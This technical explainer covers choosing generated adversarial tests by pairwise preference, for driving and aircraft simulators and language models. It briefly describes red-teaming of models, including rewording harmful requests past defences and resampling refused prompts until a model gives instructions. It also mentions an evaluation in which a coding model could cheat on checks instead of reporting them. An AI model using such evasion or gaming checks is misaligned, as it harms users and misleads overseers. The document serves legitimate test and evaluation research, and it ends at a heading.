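# Selecting automatically generated adversarial tests by pairwise preference

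## Generated adversarial tests and pairwise comparison

Adversarial test generation uses a program to search for situations in which another system fails. The system under test may be software that drives a car, software that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, or a language model that answers the public. The program that searches, called the generator, proposes candidate tests, such as a pedestrian who steps out at a bad moment or a prompt that draws out dangerous instructions. A candidate produces a failure if the system under test breaks a stated requirement during the test. Generators produce many candidates, and much of their output is useless for testing, so engineers need a way to choose. One way is to compare two candidates and keep the better one.

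### Why failures need a search

Mature systems rarely fail. US drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles and a fatal one about once every 100 million, according to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017). Google's self-driving cars had driven 1.9 million miles at that point. At human rates, that distance would produce about four reported crashes and 0.02 fatal ones, so the mileage provided almost no information about fatal crashes. Google also kept updating its software, so the newest version had driven even fewer miles.

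Simulation makes it easy to test a vehicle over many miles, but most of those miles are still uneventful. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of rare dangerous events and driving environments with a great many dimensions (every road user has a position, a speed and a next move). Nearly all randomly sampled runs contain only ordinary traffic.

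The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it would appear about 10,000 times in a billion.

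Tests of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, measured the waste directly. The system tells pilots to climb, descend or hold when aircraft come too close. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested it with random simulation and a guided search on 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, giving each method the same computing time. They counted near mid-air collisions, which Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Random simulation found none at any time budget, up to roughly 2,500 seconds, while the guided search found more the longer it ran. Because the methods had equal time rather than equal numbers of runs, the comparison already accounts for the guided search's extra computation.

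### Adaptive stress testing

That guided search is called adaptive stress testing, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) described it formally in an earlier version of *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The simulator contains the system under test and its environment. At each time step, the environment produces disturbances, such as a change in the wind, a pedestrian moving or another aircraft turning. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. An ordinary simulation draws disturbances at random from that model, but in adaptive stress testing a learning agent picks them to try to make the system under test fail.

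This turns the search into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential decisions, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Here the state is the simulator's state and the action is a disturbance. Reinforcement learning then performs the search, adjusting the agent's choices by trial and error to increase the total reward. The agent doesn't need to see inside the system under test. The researchers had ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so their agent picked seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of picking disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter.

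The reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, the agent pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.
- At every step before the end, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it picked.

The miss distance lets the agent tell a near thing from a hopeless attempt, which speeds up the search a good deal. The logarithms are there because adding them is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one run reaches a collision through disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01 and their logarithms sum to about −4.6. Another run gets there through 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, which gives 0.000081 and about −9.4. Both runs earn the bonus, but the first has the higher total. Provided the bonus is large enough compared with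 the penalty, any failure beats any non-failure, and a likelier failure beats a less likely one. The agent is therefore looking for the most likely path to a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulator, $T$ the last step and $E$ the set of failure states.

Likelihood matters because in many settings a determined adversary can nearly always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The likelihood term ranks such cases lower, although it does not test whether a failure was avoidable.

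Koren and his co-authors give a small driving example. A car approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, while a pedestrian 2 metres away walks at 1 metre per second. The agent controls the pedestrian's movement and the noise in the car's sensors. The penalty for a run without a collision includes the final distance between car and pedestrian, so early in training the agent learns to bring the two together.

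Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. That bound applies to each path separately, so many unlikely paths can still add up to a substantial risk, which the search does not calculate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding the most likely failure. The bound also depends on finding the true optimum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local one. They add that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. If the pedestrian model is wrong, the search can pick the wrong failure as most likely.

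Researchers have since applied the method to language models. In *ASTPrompter* (2024), a model fails when it generates unsafe text, and the generator looks for prompts that cause this failure and are also probable as language.

Even a good search leaves many results to sort through. In one deliberately hard variant, Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor, TCAS, does not. They started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of those 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision. These came from only 10 of the starting encounters, so some may be close to repeats.

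### Candidates, pairs and judges

In a driving simulator, a candidate test is usually another vehicle's path. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a system that starts from a recorded traffic scene and alters one other vehicle's trajectory so that the vehicle threatens the car under test.

For a language model, each candidate is a prompt and the model's response, because the prompt alone does not show whether anything went wrong. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sends each new prompt to the target model, compares the response with the response to a stored prompt, and keeps the prompt that led to the more unsafe response. But one response is only a sample of what the model might say. Jones and colleagues found that repeating a prompt that a model usually refuses can sometimes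 yield useful instructions.

A preference pair consists of two candidates and a label marking which one is preferred for a stated purpose. The purpose must be stated because "better" can mean more dangerous, more realistic or more relevant, and the preferred candidate often depends on which is meant. The judge is whatever supplies the label.

A human expert can make the pairwise comparisons. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) models realistic landing paths for air taxis, which had no flight data because they were not yet flying. An expert viewed two sets of simulated landings at a time and chose the set that looked more realistic. A few minutes of the expert's time were enough to produce a usable model. The landings were meant for use in later collision tests, but the expert was not asked to judge how dangerous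 they were.

Rainbow Teaming uses the language model Llama 2 70B as its judge and instructs it to pick the more unsafe of two responses and to ignore the prompts that produced them.

SAGE compares two paths by scoring each one as a weighted measure of the danger to the car under test minus a weighted penalty for unnatural driving. The path with the higher score is preferred if the gap exceeds a set margin. A separate map rule ranks any path that stays within the road rules above any path that does not.

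Unlike the other judges, a formula produces scores before any pairs are formed, so the pairs add no information. SAGE builds them only because its training method takes pairs as input. With a person or a language model, no such scores exist beforehand. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a calibrated number on either, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) extends the point to AI judges.

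### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to get from comparisons back to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every candidate has a hidden score $s$ and that the judge's choices depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_a - s_b))}$$

If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, the gap is 1 and the judge picks *a* with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The model allows for a judge who is sometimes inconsistent, especially when the candidates' scores are close. Katz and her co-authors use the same formula because they did not expect an expert to tell realistic landings apart perfectly.

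| Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Gap | Probability that the judge prefers *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 0.73 |
| −5 | −6 | 1 | 0.73 |

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the fitted scores are those with the lowest total loss. If the model gives a test a 0.73 probability of winning, the loss is 0.31 if that test wins and 1.31 if it loses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

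The formula assumes that a single score per candidate can account for all of the judge's preferences. If *a* beats *b* with probability 0.73 and *b* beats *c* with probability 0.73, the two score gaps add up to 2, and *a* has to beat *c* with probability 0.88. No set of scores fits a judge who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. A judge could easily do this by attending to danger in one pair and to realism in the next. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the formula holds exactly when each candidate can be given a positive strength such that the odds of *a* beating *b* equal the ratio of their strengths. A candidate's score is the logarithm of its strength. When this condition fails, the fitting procedure still returns the scores that best approximate the judge's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with more weight on pairs that appear often in the data.

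The last two rows of the table matter most for test selection. Adding the same number to every score changes no probability, so comparisons can't reveal where zero is. A ranking alone therefore can't show whether the best candidate is good enough. If a generator proposes twenty paths for an oncoming car and all twenty are physically impossible, the judge can still compare them and the model will still rank one of them first.

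Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied this problem in ordinary language model output, where a common procedure draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score. The number of cases in which the procedure accepted a response that was merely the least bad more than doubled as the number of responses rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let labellers reject all the responses. Rejection gets a score of zero, so a positive score means that labellers would, on balance, rather have the response than nothing. With that threshold and a procedure that could decline to answer, these false acceptances fell by 70 per cent in their experiment on film-review text. The equivalent for test selection would be a third answer, "neither is usable as a test". SAGE's map rule partly serves this purpose because it checks a candidate without comparing it with another.

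### Three uses of a preference

Engineers can use preferences at different points in the process. The simplest use is to choose among finished candidates. After the generator has proposed them and the system under test has responded, the judge decides which to keep. This is a filter, since it discards some candidates and leaves the generator unchanged. Rainbow Teaming selects prompts this way, but it also uses the surviving prompts as starting material for new ones. The judge's earlier choices therefore affect later prompts, even though the model that writes them stays the same.

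Preferences can also decide which test to run next, which is useful when each run is resource-intensive. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) test autonomous systems against ethical criteria, such as how a power grid distributes its resources. Their method learns what a stakeholder cares about from comparisons between past outcomes, then proposes scenarios that look both informative and relevant to those concerns. They argue that random sampling wastes evaluations and often misses important cases. However, their method can rule out a scenario based on a prediction, before anyone has seen how the system would handle it.

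Preferences can also train the generator, which changes the candidates it proposes. SAGE adjusts its path-generating model on preference pairs, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), to make paths like the preferred ones more probable and paths like the rejected ones less probable.

The judge's mistakes have different consequences in filtering and in training. In filtering, a wrong label adds one bad test to the set or removes one good test, which an engineer can recover if they kept the discards. In training, a systematic error shifts everything the generator produces from then on, and there may be no discarded tests to recover because the generator has stopped producing them. However, a filter can only select from the tests the generator produces, so if none of them involves a cyclist, the final set won't include one either.

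Some systems combine these uses. During training, SAGE selects for danger and naturalness. Afterward, it draws several paths for each scene, ranks them by the same two measures, and returns the top one. A flaw in either measure can therefore distort both the training and the final ranking.

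## What makes a generated failure worth keeping

A judge can choose sensibly between two candidates only after someone has decided what a good test is. The aim is an effective example, which meets five conditions:

- It makes the system under test fail.
- It is physically possible.
- It is plausible, meaning that something like it could happen in real use.
- A competent system could have avoided the failure.
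- It adds something to the tests that engineers already hold.

A candidate can meet four of these and still be useless.

### Real failures in possible situations

A driving simulator registers a collision automatically, but someone has to decide what counts as harm in a language model's response. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two models. The attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as failures of the model, ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent depending on the evaluator and the model. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand, which gave rates of 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other. Some of the disagreement was error, as when an evaluator flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, and some came from differing definitions.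 When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged the story as violent and two others treated it as parody. The evaluator closest to the hand labels was a language model that gave yes-or-no answers under written criteria.

Generators often reword a harmful request to get it past a model's defences, and the new wording may no longer ask for anything harmful. If a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi becomes a question about securing one's own, a model that answers has not failed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) guards against this by judging the response against the original request. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), people rate from 1 to 5 how well a reworded text keeps the original meaning, and the rewording passes if its average rating reaches a threshold.

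In driving, the equivalent trick is to break the laws of motion. Nie and colleagues note that generators designed to cause collisions can produce a car that spins in place, or makes an impossible turn, to hit the car under test. Checking paths against physical limits catches many of these cases. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count the time steps at which the attacking car exceeds 7 m/s² of acceleration, 12.65 m/s³ of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. A rule-based generator that aimed cars at an interception point broke a limit in 73 per cent of time steps on average, compared with 0.04 per cent for their own generator, CARS. A car spinning in place could still pass this check, because sideways acceleration is speed times turning rate and the car's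 speed is zero. To catch it, the check also needs a model of steering in which a car can't turn without moving.

### Solvable scenarios

A scenario is solvable if a competent system could get through it without failing. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes an unsolvable one, in which a car in the next lane drives straight into the side of the car under test, and the car under test cannot avoid the collision. Even a perfect system would fail this test, so a failure gives no information about the system's quality.

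A test can be solvable even if the crash would be another driver's fault. *AuthSim* (2025) treats collisions that the other car causes deliberately as meaningless, and by that standard 270 of its 287 collisions were effective. But good drivers avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault, such as when a parked car pulls out without warning, and a rule based purely on blame would discard those tests.

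Finding one way for the car to avoid a collision proves that a scenario is solvable, but a search that finds none proves very little. *RiskStage* (2026) tries a range of speed changes and sideways movements, and keeps a scenario if the car's recorded path ends in a collision and at least one alternative doesn't. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use a rule that needs less computation and covers only the last two seconds. They class a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They assume braking of 6.5 m/s² and a margin of 1.5 metres, so the stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/13 + 1.5$, or 14.5 metres at 13 m/s. The formula leaves out reaction time, and the researchers call the measure weak evidence. It classed about 40 per cent of collisions as avoidable in one set-up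 and 80 per cent in another, where the car under test followed a different speed policy.

Xiao and colleagues replace the driver instead. They replay the attacking car's path exactly, put a reference driver in the other seat, and keep the collision only if

$$C(\text{system under test}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C(\text{reference driver}) = 0$$

where $C$ is 1 for a run that ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. This ties the test to a legal standard. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, supplies two driver models for separating preventable motorway scenarios from unpreventable ones, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains. A UN forum approved broader rules in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

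However, competent drivers differ in which collisions they can avoid. The researchers used three reference models. The one from Regulation 157 avoided 88.7 per cent of the CARS collisions, the one from Japan avoided 79.7 per cent, and the one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper responses to danger, avoided 97.1 per cent. All three avoided 73.8 per cent and none avoided 2.2 per cent, so whether the remaining 24 per cent count as avoidable depends on the choice of driver. The Regulation 157 driver avoided only 7.3 to 44.8 per cent of the collisions from three other generators, so most of their failures might be worthless by this test. The figures may be somewhat harsh, because the reference drivers can brake but not steer to avoid a collision. At roundabouts, where braking alone prevents fewer collisions, the CARS figure fell to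 57.5 per cent.

A language model can nearly always decline a harmful request, so solvability matters more when the model has a job to do. In one set of tests in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a coding model had to fix a bug, but one of the program's checks could never pass and the instructions forbade changing the checks. This made the job impossible, but the scenario was still solvable because the model could report the problem instead of cheating.

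### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Adaptive stress testing has no built-in preference for avoidable or novel failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simulation in which two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A failure meant that the lead car came too close to a pedestrian or to the car behind. In all 25 failures the search returned, the lead car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved up to the car.

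The researchers tried two changes to the reward, each in a separate experiment. One paid the search for finding failures unlike those it already had. To compare two paths, they cut each into the same number of segments, took the centre of each segment and averaged the distances between matching centres. The search ran for the same number of iterations as before:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
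| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving software. The other 15 were still caused by the pedestrian, because the distance between two paths does not indicate who could have prevented the collision.

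The other change used the RSS rules. A collision earned the full reward only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run. In a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian, the researchers drew 1,000 runs from each version of the trained search. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. Under the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most it lasted more than a quarter of the run. Part of that improvement was built in, because the researchers used RSS both to set the reward and to measure the results. They left combining the two changes for future work.

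Path distance can also miss repetition, because the same cut-in on two different stretches of road gives two paths that lie far apart on the map. Ghazal and colleagues avoid this by recording each vehicle's position relative to the car under test, along with its speed in bands of 10 mph. The distance between two scenarios is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct entries that appear in both. Two vehicles recorded at two moments make four entries per scenario. If the only difference is that one vehicle does 34 mph instead of 32, all four entries match and the distance is 0. If one vehicle is in a different position at one moment, the scenarios share three of five distinct entries and the distance is 0.4. But a change from 39 to 41 mph at one moment also gives 0.4, because it crosses into the next band. A repeated cut-in can therefore be counted as new because of a small difference in speed.

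Counting types of collision is a coarser measure and less likely to mislead in this way. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 12 distinct types in a single run against Baidu's Apollo driving software, twice as many as earlier methods found.

### Labels for single moments

People can help to steer a search without comparing whole runs. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had people label individual moments of simulated driving as dangerous or safe. The system under test drove on a three-lane highway by choosing among five actions, such as braking or changing lane, and the search controlled the eight nearest vehicles. There was no good probability model for such choices, so the researchers dropped the likelihood term from the reward. They trained a classifier on the labels and rewarded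 the search at each step by

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$$

where $\mu$ is the classifier's average danger score for that moment, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its scores, $h$ is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and $\beta$ puts the two on a similar scale. The less certain the classifier, the more the reward depends on distance.

They compared this with a search that used distance alone. In one of two starting set-ups, the median share of each failure run that broke the RSS rules rose from 21 to 32 per cent. This is a fairer check than the one in the 2019 experiment because the reward did not use RSS.

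The researchers also tried to identify critical moments without people. The driving software assigns a value to each action, so they marked a moment as critical if the best action's value was much higher than the average. This gave only a slight improvement, and they explain why it can mislead. When a car is boxed in by traffic at a safe distance, the moment is marked as critical because any action except holding its speed would cause a crash. Just before an inevitable collision, every action is equally bad, so the moment isn't marked. A person would correctly label that moment dangerous, but the label would be the same if the car could still escape, so it doesn't help determine solvability. The labels also don't show which of two dangerous runs is the better test.

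### Filtering with no preferences

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) filters for three requirements: a high risk of collision, a way for a competent driver to avoid it, and realistic movement by the other car. The method uses no preference pairs and leaves the underlying traffic model unchanged.

That model has learned from recorded traffic how people drive. At each decision, it assigns a probability to each of 3,969 possible moves for the other car, where a move is a combination of acceleration and turning rate. SaFeR keeps only the 20 most probable moves. It then estimates which of these would leave the car under test a way to escape and, among those, picks the one that brings the two cars closest.

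The escape test starts from a function $h$, which is −1 when the gap between the cars is more than 0.3 metres and 16 when it is not. The value of a state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is a way of driving the car under test. For each way of driving, the maximum picks out the worst moment, and the minimum then selects the way of driving whose worst moment is least bad. If the value is −1, at least one way of driving avoids the collision. If it is 16, none does. Computing this exactly is impractical, so a neural network estimates it from 300,000 simulated interactions, and SaFeR treats any estimate above zero as meaning no escape. Moves without an escape receive a penalty that puts them behind all the others. But SaFeR always takes one of the 20 moves, so when none leaves an escape it settles for the least bad.

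The evaluation used 1,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's data. The car under test first replayed its recorded path without reacting, which showed whether the other car posed a real threat. Then a planner that could react controlled the car in the same scenes.

| Version of SaFeR | Collisions when the car replays its path | Scenes the planner solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 most probable moves | 20.3% | 90.1% |
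| 20 most probable moves | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| 50 most probable moves | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| 20 moves, no escape test | 82.7% | 52.7% |

Dropping the escape test raised the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points but lowered the share of solved scenes by 33.8 points. A rival generator, ADV-BMT, had the highest collision rate, at 91.5 per cent, but the planner solved only 32.4 per cent of its scenes. The second column means little by itself because a scene with no threat is easy to solve, as the first row shows. Widening the choice to 50 moves added few collisions and made the other car's speeds much less like those in real traffic.

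These scenes are threatening and mostly solvable, but they are not yet failures. A car that replays a recording can't react, and the planner passed most of the tests. To get effective examples, an engineer would still have to run the system under test and keep the scenes in which it crashes. The solution rate may also overstate how many scenes are solvable, because the planner that produced it had driven in a third of the interactions used to train the escape test.

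### Checks before comparisons

A pass/fail check suits the question of whether a test scenario is possible. It also suits whether the scenario is solvable, once engineers have fixed a reference driver, and whether the system failed, once they have written down the requirement. Plausibility and severity come in degrees, so comparison suits them better.

Kissane and colleagues asked a language model to rate the realism of test transcripts from 0 to 10. The ratings bunched around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labelled transcripts of real use as tests. They also showed the model a test next to a real transcript and had it pick out the test. Scoring each test by the share of pairs in which it passed as real gave a much smoother spread of scores.

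A fixed plausibility threshold is also hard to set, because one high enough to remove every silly scenario would remove some essential tests too. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool in which one model tests another through simulated conversations, includes a classifier that sends unrealistic steps back for rewriting. Anthropic found the classifier hard to calibrate because some tests depend on odd details, such as giving the model unusual authority. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also observes that edge cases essential to an evaluation tend to score lower on plausibility.

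Comparing candidates on one quality alone can make them worse in other ways. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly kept the more realistic of two versions of a test step. The tests became more realistic but drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to examine. Selection therefore needs a separate check that each candidate still tests the intended behaviour.

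The tempting shortcut is to put everything into one weighted score. Suppose engineers rate danger and unnaturalness from 0 to 10, subtract the second from the first, and take off a further penalty if the path is impossible:

| Candidate | Danger | Unnaturalness | Possible? | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car drives smoothly through a building | 10 | 1 | No | 6 | 4 |
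| Car spins in place | 10 | 3 | No | 4 | 2 |
| Car cuts in sharply | 5 | 2 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Car merges early | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 3, both impossible candidates beat the sharp cut-in. With a penalty of 5, the spinning car no longer beats it, but the car that drives through a building still ranks first. Possible candidates can score as low as −10 and impossible ones as high as 10 before the penalty, so only a penalty above 20 is certain to separate them. A penalty that large is effectively a pass/fail check. Nie and colleagues object to weighted scores on similar grounds, which is why SAGE keeps its map rule separate.

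It makes more sense to discard the impossible and unsolvable candidates first and compare only the rest on plausibility and severity. Novelty needs a separate step because it depends on the tests already in the set. A judge comparing two sharp cut-ins can pick the more dangerous one without knowing that the set already has 99 like it. Each added test changes what counts as new, so engineers have to repeat this step as the set grows.

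The main risk of checking first is that a faulty check silently removes good tests. A reference driver that can only brake will reject every failure that a competent driver would have avoided by steering. When reference drivers disagree, as they did on 24 per cent of the CARS collisions, engineers can keep the candidate and record which drivers avoided the collision.

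## Learning from people which scenarios to test

People can't compare every pair of candidates that pass the initial checks, since even 50 candidates make 1,225 pairs. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) reports how long five people took to rank 500 pairs of traffic simulations. They took 0.7 seconds on average for a pair with one road user, 9.8 seconds for a pair with 20 and 42.1 seconds for a pair with 80. At that pace, one person would have needed about 633 days to label all the preference data in the paper's experiments.

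The alternative is to ask people about a few pairs, fit a model to their answers and use it to score everything else. The model has to score candidates by measurable features, such as how hard a vehicle brakes, so that engineers can score a new candidate as soon as they have measured it. If the model instead learned a separate score for each candidate, answers about old candidates would not help score a new one.

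### Weighing the features of a landing

The standard US model of how crewed aircraft fly near each other came from nine months of radar data with almost 400,000 encounters. No such data existed for air taxis, so Katz and colleagues modeled a landing as a Markov decision process in which the aircraft picks a vertical and a horizontal acceleration at each step. They then inferred the reward from comparisons.

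That reward has five parts. The researchers fixed two of them, a large bonus for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards, so that the expert would not have to make obvious comparisons. The expert's comparisons determine the weights of the other three, which are penalties for jerk, acceleration and speed close to the ground. These weights are positive and add up to 1, so only the trade-off between the three penalties is unknown.

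Each round has five steps:

1. The program holds a large sample of possible weightings, which at the start are spread evenly.
2. It picks two of them and calculates the best way to fly under each.
3. It simulates landings with both ways of flying, from the same random starting points, and plots the two sets.
4. The expert picks the set that looks more realistic.
5. The program updates its beliefs about the weights and draws a new sample.

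The expert compares sets because a way of flying can look natural from one starting point and odd from another. The update in the last step is Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid I) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-I\,[R_w(\tau_a)-R_w(\tau_b)]\right)}\; p(w)$$

Here $w$ is a weighting and $p(w)$ is the belief in it before the expert answers. $I$ is +1 if the expert prefers set *a* and −1 if the expert prefers set *b*, and $R_w(\tau)$ is the average reward of a set of landings under that weighting. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula, so belief in each weighting rises or falls according to how well it predicted the answer.

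To do one update by hand, suppose only two weightings are possible and both are equally likely. Set *a* is smooth but fast near the ground, with average penalties of 1 for jerk, 4 for speed near the ground and 1 for acceleration. Set *b* is jerky but slow near the ground, with penalties of 4, 1 and 2.

| | Mostly jerk | Mostly ground speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (jerk, ground speed, acceleration) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
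| Reward of set *a* | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Reward of set *b* | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Probability that the expert picks *b* | 0.198 | 0.881 |
| Belief before the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the expert picks *b* | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last row comes from multiplying each belief by the probability above it, which gives 0.099 and 0.440, and dividing both products by their sum. If the expert then gives the same answer to an equally revealing pair, belief in the ground-speed weighting rises to 0.95. If the expert gives the opposite answer to that pair, it falls to 0.40. One mistaken answer therefore shifts belief away from the correct weighting but doesn't rule out any weighting.

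Three continuous weights allow infinitely many weightings, so the program can't list them all. Instead, it samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws more weightings from regions where probability is high.

### Choosing the next comparison

Asking a person to compare two sets of landings that look the same is useless, because every weighting predicts a 0.5 chance of either answer and the beliefs don't change. Katz and her co-authors tried two ways of finding better pairs.

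Their multiobjective method takes every pair of sampled weightings and picks the one that maximises

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

The product is large when both weightings are believable, the distance is large when they differ, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two. With a small $\mu$ the method learned slowly, probably because the weightings were too alike to give an informative comparison. Performance improved as $\mu$ rose, up to about 500.

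The other method, probabilistic Q-Eval, tries to split the remaining possibilities in half. It averages the samples to find their centre and draws a boundary halfway between each pair of weightings. Among the boundaries closest to the centre, it picks the one that divides the samples most evenly.

Both methods came close to the correct weights after about 40 questions, and the multiobjective method got there faster. Generating a question took up to 15 seconds, so the researchers estimated that the whole session would take an expert roughly 15 minutes. In these tests, however, a program answered the questions in place of an expert, using hidden weights that the researchers had chosen. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a known set of weights, but not that a pilot would find the resulting landings realistic.

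The researchers also made the program answer wrongly at random. An error rate of 10 per cent did little harm, and at 20 per cent the estimate still came close to the right weights after about 40 questions. At 30 per cent it did not approach them. This is probably a harsh test, because a real expert would make most of their mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal.

The expert compares only ways of flying that always take the action with the highest value. The finished model instead picks actions partly at random, to give testers a variety of landings, so the expert never judges how realistic that variety is.

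Katz and her co-authors generated their questions from complete ways of flying because an older approach, volume removal, could produce aircraft that never landed. Volume removal looks for the question whose answer should eliminate the most possible weightings. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that it has a worse flaw, which is that it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. Either answer has a probability of one half under every weighting, and the formula counts this as eliminating half the possibilities. In practice the method often works because the optimiser gets stuck before it finds this useless solution, but it still tends to produce very hard questions. In one of their examples, a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 m/s asks whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s.

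Their replacement is information gain:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even chance. The left-hand term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. The right-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give easily.

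In the landing example, the program's uncertainty before the answer is 0.996 bits. The uncertainty under the two weightings averages 0.622 bits, so the question yields an expected 0.37 bits of information. A question about two identical sets yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that no two-way comparison can yield more than 1 bit, and the yield tends to shrink as the model learns. Bıyık and his co-authors also derived a stopping rule, which assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and ends the questioning when no remaining question's expected information exceeds its penalty.

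People seem to notice the difference between volume removal and information gain. In the user studies in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), volume removal produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart, and information gain avoided this. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning from preferences, includes Katz's multiobjective method as another remedy for near-identical options. The library also lets people answer "about equal", which speeds up learning. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard.

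### Picking one scenario out of several

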